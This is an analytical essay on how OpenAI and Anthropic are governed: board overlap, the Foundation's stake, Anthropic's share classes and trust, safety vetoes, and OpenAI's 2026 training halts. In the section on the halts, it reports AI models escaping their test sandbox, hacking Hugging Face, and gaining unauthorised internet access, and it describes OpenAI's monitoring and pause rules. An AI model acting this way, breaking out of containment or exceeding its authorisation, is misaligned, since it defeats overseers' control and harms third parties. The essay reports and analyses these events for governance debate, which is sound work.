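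The Foundation could use its Class N shares to replace those three with directors willing to dismiss Altman. If it decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could do this. Two of the eleven, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, apparently have no vote at the operating company, so a group of those two and four others could not dismiss Altman directly but could replace the directors who refused. This would be slower and much more public than a vote to dismiss him, and Altman would probably know about it in advance because he also sits on the Foundation's board.

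### One set of directors on two boards

The Foundation's control of the company depends on its willingness to disagree with a company board made up mostly of its own directors. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, also sat on the operating company's board. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove them means almost nothing and could even shield management. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk.

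OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The events of 2023 partly support this, because the old nonprofit board knew too little about the business to supervise it. Directors who attend the company's meetings see its plans and test results. But a supervisor can get this information without being a director of the company. Under the memorandum, Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and to receive the same papers, although he is not a director.

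The attorneys general accepted the overlap with conditions. Directors on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each, and within a year a second Foundation director had to serve on that board alone. Jennings said she wanted the safety mission to take priority over the company's financial interests. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. That duty is a real constraint on a decision to give up control, but a weaker one on ordinary deference to the chief executive, because a court would have to find that directors breached it by failing to act.

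In September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) criticized OpenAI for not having named the second separate director. The Foundation also had no chief executive and no publicly known staff of its own for supervising the company. That month Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board. He wrote that he saw a significant risk of losing control of AI and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptably small. If he sits only on the Foundation's board, his appointment meets Delaware's requirement of two separate directors. It may not satisfy California, whose wording calls for someone who was already a director in October 2025.

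The best evidence on separate boards comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, 2021) compares such companies by "managerial distance", a measure of how separate the foundation's leadership is from the company's. An earlier version of the study covered 113 companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better where the distance was greater, apparently because the foundation's directors then judged the business as an outside owner would.

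This finding weakens but does not refute OpenAI's case for shared directors. Well-run companies may be more willing to accept separate supervision. The study also measures financial performance, and an outside owner who is good at overseeing profit may not be good at spotting danger.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compares foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and the companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. Low debt and a patient owner should make a costly pause in development easier to bear. The lower management turnover is harder to interpret, because it could mean that foundations choose good managers and give them time, or that they tolerate poor ones.

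A foundation can still act forcefully. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half, its controlling foundation pressed for faster change, and the chief executive left. Later that year, the chairman and six other directors left because they could not agree with the foundation about the board, and the foundation's chairman became the company's chairman. The foundation had its own view of the business, and its leaders did not depend on the company's management. OpenAI's Foundation has the same formal power, but to use it this way, most of its directors would have to remove themselves or close colleagues.

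### What $167 billion does to the Foundation's judgment

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million in assets and ended it with about $167 billion. A tax filing obtained by The New York Times lists $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

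The inequality for an executive's decision also applies to an institution. A safety halt that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the Foundation about $14 billion, more than 300 times its grants in 2025. Under the old structure, with a stake of about 2%, the same fall from a $500 billion valuation would have cost the nonprofit only about $1 billion, although it might also have lost some of the profit above the caps. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they may still care about it because $14 billion could pay for a great deal of medical research.

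On safety and security issues, the law bars the operating company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission. This includes the Foundation's financial interests, since it is a stockholder. But the mission is to benefit humanity, and directors could sincerely believe that the Foundation's grants do so, and therefore that a higher share price serves the mission. Counsel could tell them to ignore the share price, but it would be hard to tell whether they had.

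The warrant, a right to more shares, pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution would serve the public better. The 15-year term limits that effect. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. If a pause stopped growth for a year, the price would have to rise by 17.9% a year over the remaining 14, which is only slightly harder. The warrant therefore gives the directors a stronger reason to resist permanent limits on OpenAI's growth than to resist a pause. Like any option, it also makes risky bets more attractive.

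Nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in one company, and a prudent investor would normally diversify. The Foundation can raise cash without giving up control by selling ordinary shares and keeping its Class N stock, so it needs a market for its shares much more than it needs a buyer for the company. This gives it an interest in a stock offering, which could conflict with a safety committee's wish for delay.

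The Foundation's status as a public charity helps it put off selling shares. Ellen Aprill of UCLA explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies. A private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion, and normally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Losing public-charity status could therefore force the Foundation to sell shares and perhaps give up control.

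A takeover could still tempt the Foundation's directors. At the average premium of 35.9% in the American deals from 1999 to 2007, the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025 would have brought in an extra $50 billion, but the Foundation would have lost the right to appoint the company's directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete, far more than the 1.8% to 3.5% that Dyck and Zingales estimated for American companies. Both estimates measure what control is worth to a buyer. Because the Foundation's purpose is to use control for other people, it can't rely on either estimate to decide what price to accept.

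The only known test of the Foundation's independence is Musk's 2025 bid, which the directors refused even though it was worth more than three times the stake reportedly on offer to them. But Musk was Altman's rival and was suing OpenAI, so refusing him served both the mission as the directors saw it and Altman's interests. A bid from a friendly buyer who offered Altman a senior job would be a better test.

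### The sale of Hershey

The closest precedent for an attorney general stopping a charity's sale is the attempted sale of the chocolate maker Hershey. A trust that supports a school for needy children held about 31% of the company's equity and 77% of its votes. In July 2002, news broke that the trustees planned to sell this controlling stake to diversify the trust's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it could harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, and in September the trustees abandoned the sale and turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

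Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale, a gain of over 25% after adjusting for the market. It fell to $65 after the cancellation, an adjusted loss of nearly 12%. They estimate that stopping the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which about $850 million belonged to the trust. In their view, the attorney general protected a town and its voters at the expense of the children he was supposed to represent.

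The price changes are strong evidence that investors expected a buyer to pay well, but weaker evidence that the trust was running Hershey badly, because part of any takeover premium reflects savings that only the buyer can make. They also don't measure what the town would have lost. In 2016 Hershey turned down an offer of $107 a share from the food company Mondelez. This was nearly three times the 2002 peak after adjusting for a share split, though the whole stock market had also risen.

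The interests an attorney general might cite against a sale overlap much more with those of the charity's beneficiaries at OpenAI than they did at Hershey. Hershey's trust existed for schoolchildren, and local jobs were outside its purpose. OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone, so an official who blocked a sale to a careless buyer would be protecting them. But an elected official could also use this broad mandate to favor jobs in California or a politically convenient buyer, and a price fall like Hershey's could not show whether the public had gained.

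## Trust and founder control at Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and owned about $140 billion of the company's shares at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors but has no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on nearly all other matters. Most governance changes at Anthropic therefore need the agreement of both the trust and the founders, who have different incentives.

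### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and NDTV Profit describe each class's rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
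| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Class N stock lets such partners share in the profits without ordinary votes. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. These shares become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer.

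The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can cast all of its 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6%, according to Financial Express, which gives the seven about 61% when they agree. The Amodeis need two of the other five founders to control the Class F share, and those five could outvote them, so Dario Amodei lacks the personal protection that Elon Musk has at SpaceX. Benjamin Mann, who joined Anthropic in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

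If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A yes-or-no vote can tie with six founders but not with seven. A merger that then won 60% of the Class A votes would have 60% of the overall vote. The founders' own shares, about 22% of Class A, would still count in the Class A vote.

A founder who sells too many shares can lose their LLC membership, but Lichtenberg reports that each could give away 98% of their shares and remain a member. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.25% of Anthropic and still cast a majority of the votes. At SpaceX, Musk could keep comparable control with just under 4%.

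### The 2023 trust and the objection to it

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to fill a gap in the law on public benefit corporations, under which only shareholders can elect directors and enforce their duty to the public. Anthropic and the lawyers who helped design the trust, including John Morley of Yale Law School, argued that some directors should answer to people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees must use their power to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

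The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor investors vote on them. Their pay is flat and they may not own Anthropic shares, because a trustee with shares would lose money whenever caution slowed the company down. But a trustee who wants to keep a well-paid seat still has to stay on good terms with the other trustees, which may discourage a lone objector.

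Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four built a career in AI safety, and they would need outside advice to judge a dispute over a model.

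The directors the trust elects have money at stake because most of their pay is in stock. One of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, also set up a charitable fund that expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express.

The main objection to the trust concerned a clause that Anthropic had disclosed in 2023. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to appoint more directors. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an untested design, but its announcement did not give the thresholds. Critics imagined an activist investor who bought enough shares to reach the threshold, installed managers who cared only about profit, and sold the shares at a higher price. Amazon and Google already owned large stakes,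 so a handful of companies might together have reached the threshold. One suggested remedy was to give each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares, so that an owner with 100 times as many shares would have only ten times as many votes.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found no such override in the charter in force in early October 2026. Under that charter, Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A second unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, may limit whom the trust can appoint.

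In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic also said that the company could take the trustees to court, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. It did not mention any public official with a role like that of the attorneys general at OpenAI. The company and its stockholders, whom the trust is meant to restrain, therefore have the clearest right to enforce it.

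### A buyer makes an offer

1. **The trust receives notice.** The October charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including a transfer of most of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model, as loops describes. The trustees have no veto, but they have time to speak to their directors or replace them. The rule on models might also catch a license-and-hire deal, which the OpenAI Foundation's consent rights miss.
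2. **The board decides whether to sign.** The trust elects four of the seven directors, who can turn down the highest bidder in favor of a safer one because Anthropic is a PBC.
3. **The shareholders vote.** The merger needs a majority of all the votes, so four founders can approve or defeat it whatever every other shareholder wants.

A hostile buyer who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

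The founders and the trust's directors can each stop a sale, but their reasons would differ. At the 35.9% average premium in the American deals from 1999 to 2007, each founder's shares would gain about $7 billion, while the trustees would gain nothing. The trust's directors are therefore the main check if the founders want to sell to a careless buyer. If the buyer also offered the founders jobs or better terms than other shareholders, directors with nothing to gain would have to negotiate the sale, or a court could make the founders prove that the deal was fair.

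### The trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, which takes a majority of the board. They can elect and remove the Class T directors, NDTV Profit explains, but the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the Amodeis and the third director elected by shareholders all opposed his dismissal, the trust's four directors would have to be unanimous. The trustees could replace any who refused, and the board could vote again.

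A vacant seat can stop the trust's directors from dismissing Amodei. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still listed as vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and a tied vote to dismiss Amodei would have failed. On other questions, the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had long been entitled to a majority, but it had held one for only about a month, from when Vas Narasimhan joined in April until Kreps resigned. The trustees could have kept the majority by filling Kreps's seat.

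Amodei would stay on the board if he were dismissed, because shareholders elect his seat and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, members lose their membership if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". A dismissal over an honest disagreement about safety would probably meet none of these conditions. If the board dismissed him for cause, he could lose both his severance and his vote, so he would have a strong reason to dispute that there was cause.

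The founders have no vote on Class T seats, so they could not vote out the trust's directors, but they could threaten to leave. Brown runs Anthropic's computing, Kaplan is its chief science officer and Olah leads its research on how models work internally. If the other founders followed Amodei and the staff followed them, the directors would face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023, with much more money at stake.

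### The founders want to weaken the trust

A charter amendment needs a board resolution before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on any amendment that harms its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block such an amendment alone.

This protection is limited because a charter can say in advance that a class of stock will convert when some event happens, such as a vote by other shareholders. The conversion would then need no later amendment, and so no consent from the trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

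The employees vote through Class E, in almost exact proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have pledged much of their wealth have less reason than an investor to put the share price first. But they also work for the founders. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive, Sam Altman, against his board in 2023, so a similar staff vote there would not have restrained him.

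The 2026 structure largely resolves the objection about outside investors. An activist cannot gain a majority by buying Class A shares, and Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares. But the trust can still be stripped of its power without its consent, now by the founders and their employees, whose decisions the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

The founders might also get around the trust without overruling it. Delaware law lets shareholders change a company's bylaws without the board's approval, and a bylaw can require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision. In *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a new majority shareholder's bylaws requiring every director to attend and agree before the board could act. The founders could try a milder rule, such as requiring a two-thirds vote to dismiss the chief executive,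 as OpenAI does. On a seven-member board, that would take five votes, one more than the trust's four. A charter can prevent this by fixing the board's voting rule itself or by requiring two-thirds of shareholder votes to change the bylaws. The two-thirds requirement is common at listed companies and exceeds the founders' 61%.

### When the founders leave

Class F has no expiry date, but it ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. The Straits Times reports that successors count too, so departing founders may be able to prolong it. Dario Amodei is 43, so Class F could easily last for decades. Class E ends when Class F does, while Class T has no set end.

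Investors would then choose the three directors whom the trust does not. According to KSL, the board would also split into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. As long as the trust chooses four of the seven directors, staggered terms add little protection against a takeover, since a hostile investor could win at most three seats. They would matter if the trust lost those four seats, because a challenger would need two annual meetings to win a majority.

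Staggered terms could also weaken the trust. Unless the charter says otherwise, Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause, and this also applies to a class of shareholders that elects its own directors. Without a charter exception, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who refused to dismiss a chief executive.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission obtains the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This safeguard is weak because the new holder could appoint most of the directors, and the law gives a PBC's directors wide freedom in how they balance its purposes.

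### The exemption from Nasdaq's rules

Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust, which was designed to be independent, can elect a majority of the board. This status allows the company to have fewer independent directors on its committees. Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

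Her seat on the nominating committee has little effect on who joins the board. The founders' votes normally settle three of the board seats, and the trust fills the others. But nominating committees usually also recommend members for the board's other committees, which at Anthropic could include the safety and risk committee. An executive whose work that committee reviews should not help choose its members. Anthropic could solve this by having her recuse herself from those decisions.

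### Protecting the mission or the founders

In its prospectus, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." When trading began, Dario Amodei promised not to bend to "business or political pressure," as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Founder control makes such a promise easier to keep, because without Class F, investors impatient for growth could elect three directors, vote down the pay plan and perhaps gather the supermajority needed to rewrite the trust.

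The founders also gained a great deal of power. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first included the trust but no founder share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Either motive would explain that aim. Investors at least knew the terms before they bought, and they paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. That price shows they expected the founders to make money, but it is little evidence about safety.

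Financial returns do not settle the question of founder control either. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida showing that technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But strong companies may find it easier to demand more than one class, and share returns do not measure harm to outsiders.

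The trustees must use their votes for the mission, but Delaware law generally lets shareholders vote in their own interest, and the reported terms of Class F include no condition about safety. The founders can also give away almost all their shares without losing control. By the reasoning in the earlier example, that should make it easier for them to accept a safety halt and harder to accept a sale or other transfer of power. People who trust the founders would welcome both effects, but those who doubt them would worry about the second.

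The lack of a time limit is weak evidence that the founders are protecting themselves. The Council of Institutional Investors wants supervoting shares to expire within seven years, and founders who meant only to guard the company through a dangerous period could have accepted some limit. But nobody knows how long that period will last, and with a fixed date, impatient investors would know how long they had to wait.

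The power to overrule the trust is more telling. The founders needed only the right to block changes to the trust to protect it from investors, but they can also make changes with their employees' support. The best defense of that ability is that trustees who elect their own successors could also go wrong, by appointing reckless directors or falling under a government's influence, and someone must be able to correct them. But Anthropic could have given that role to people outside the company. For example, it could have required a court to find that the trustees had abandoned the mission before any vote to overrule them took effect.

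## The power to stop a model on safety grounds

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust influence their companies mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop one dangerous model. A safety veto, which lets someone other than management block or delay a model on safety grounds, works faster. The chief executive keeps her job, her shares and her authority over everything else, so a veto triggers no severance.

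A veto is also less risky for a board than a dismissal. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. A board that would never dismiss a successful founder can still block a release, and the staff then have no ousted leader to follow out of the company. But the leader stays in charge, decides what to build next, and largely controls what the veto holders hear about it. The leader can also resubmit a blocked model a month later with small changes, and the veto holders have to refuse again.

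### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of the four directors leading it. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter became chair. At the time of the October 2025 restructuring, the other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

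Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made him a non-voting observer at the operating company, so, like Kolter, he is a director only of the Foundation. If nobody has left, the other three members, who are a majority of the committee, are directors of both the Foundation and the company.

The committee's powers appear in the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI:

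- **Approval.** The company and the Foundation must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- **Halting a release.** The committee can require safeguards, up to stopping the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its members do not have to show that anyone broke a rule.
- **Information.** Besides attending the company's board meetings and reading the directors' regular papers, the chair receives anything else they are given about safety.

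The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority.

An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because a release cannot go ahead until the committee agrees, whereas members who can only halt a release must learn enough to object in time. The memorandum grants both, but it ties the approval right to the practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI's public descriptions of its practice sound more like a power to halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that this group "may" review the company's decisions and that the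 committee may oversee them. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract to the attorney general but not to publish it, so outsiders cannot check which description is right.

The chair also sees only what management gives the board, so a warning that executives don't pass on never reaches him.

The memorandum also mentions halting releases but not halting training. OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 happened during testing, before any release. The committee oversees "model development and deployment" and can require safeguards, so it could probably order a training halt too, but explicit wording would prevent an argument over that power during an emergency.

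### The rule that only the mission counts

OpenAI's charter says directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and this rule also covers the committee's members. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $5 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The board of an ordinary PBC could decide that the reduction was not worth $5 billion, but OpenAI's directors may not consider that cost.

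Directors may still consider how the delay would affect humanity. A director could argue that it would slow medical research or let a less careful rival take the lead. The rule therefore excludes the financial argument against a halt but allows the argument about rivals, which safety-minded developers use more often.

Someone also has to decide whether a question concerns safety. If the directors treat a launch date as a commercial matter, they can balance interests as usual. The rule covers directors, but executives make most of the decisions. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that, according to employees, Greg Brockman, whose OpenAI stake is worth almost $30 billion, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

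### What the other developers have put in writing

Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's board. Press accounts of the prospectus name the committee's members but do not describe a veto. A Delaware board can normally overrule or dissolve its own committees, so this committee's power depends on the full board's support. The trust elects four of the seven directors, which gives the committee some backing against management. No reported term of Anthropic's charter requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when they make safety decisions.

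Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting a model's deployment or development if dangerous abilities appear before safeguards are ready.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

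The gap was widest in governance, where a developer that copied the best practices would have scored 75% and the median score was 20%. Stating who can stop a model requires no scientific breakthrough, but most frameworks left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

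These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer that ignored an excellent policy would still score well. The wording still matters, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. Under SB 53, the California law on large developers, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a small sum for these companies, but it gives them a reason to promise less. A statement that a developer may consider pausing is much harder to violate than a precise rule about when it must pause.

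### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to stop training more powerful models whenever their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its rivals did. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap for safety work.

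Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not build some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

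Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the risk reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, the dancould grow gradually with no single moment that caused alarm. The condition about being ahead is another weakness, because a company's leaders can always judge that they are not clearly ahead in a close race, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing for a pause of a year than for one of a few weeks, because a leading developer would lose little of its position in that time. A promise the company expected to break would also, arguably, have been worse than none. But the founders would lose billions of dollars in share value in a long pause, so they had a personal interest in the conclusion they reached.

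The trust could not have prevented the change. The old policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. Trust-elected directors did not become a majority of the board until April, two months after the decision.

### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its work at least five times after July 2026, when two models under test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face.

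| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack on Hugging Face | The company |
| August 7 | Work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | The company |
| Announced August 18 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until further notice | Safeguards had to catch up with the models' abilities | Altman and the company |
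| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | The company |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authorization | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". Only the August 7 slowdown followed directly from a written rule. OpenAI's framework required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman presented the longer August pause as management's choice. "We have paused some frontier RL training," he wrote in a post quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, referring to reinforcement learning,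 which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get online (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Jain, announcing the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) that the company's researchers had raised the concerns.

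None of these announcements attributes the decision to the Safety and Security Committee, and there is no publicly known case of the committee using its veto. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, the chair declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

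The committee's silence may mean that it has done little, or that it has persuaded management in private, since executives rarely propose a release they expect it to refuse. Christiano, the new member, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Outsiders could apply that standard to the committee if it published, after a delay, how many releases it had reviewed, changed and blocked.

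The halts are evidence that leaders with billions of dollars at stake will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence about the cases that matter most, because most of the halts lasted days or weeks and all followed a public embarrassment. By then, another escaped model could have hurt OpenAI's business more than a short delay. Frenkel and colleagues report that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and they added no safeguards. A veto would have been most useful then, but only if its holders knew about the emails.

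OpenAI has since given some of its staff the power to pause training runs and tests. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to suspicious activity by a model. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The people who decide whether to stop a model work for the managers whose projects they interrupt. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged safety and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Staff will use the 30-minute rule freely only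 if a false alarm does not harm their careers.

### Staff who lose money in a halt

A leader who wants to stop training has to consider how it will affect the staff who do it. Their shares may lose value, their projects stop, and rivals can offer them jobs the same day. During the August pause, OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new safeguards were in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

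The staff's reaction to a halt can cost a leader far more than the halt itself. Suppose a one-month halt would cut a company's value by 2%, but the departure of its best researchers would cut it by another 10%. A leader with a $30 billion stake would lose $600 million if the researchers stayed and $3.6 billion if they left. If they joined a competitor, the halt might not slow the technology down.

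AI safety researchers and forecasters have proposed several ways to keep staff from resisting a pause:

- Pay them mostly in cash, or buy back their shares, so that their savings don't depend on continued growth.
- Tell recruits that the company expects to pause one day and that their equity may then lose much of its value.
- Give each researcher a second role in advance, usually on a safety project, to take up when a pause begins.
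- Offer long paid leave to people who have no useful work during the pause, which also keeps them away from rivals.

OpenAI could afford to protect employees' pay from a fall in its share price. Its stock pay came to about $6 billion in 2025. If it granted that much every year and each grant vested evenly over four years, employees would hold about $15 billion of unvested stock. Making up a 10% fall in the value of that stock would cost $1.5 billion, less than 0.2% of the more than $800 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026. Employees would still lose money on the shares they already owned.

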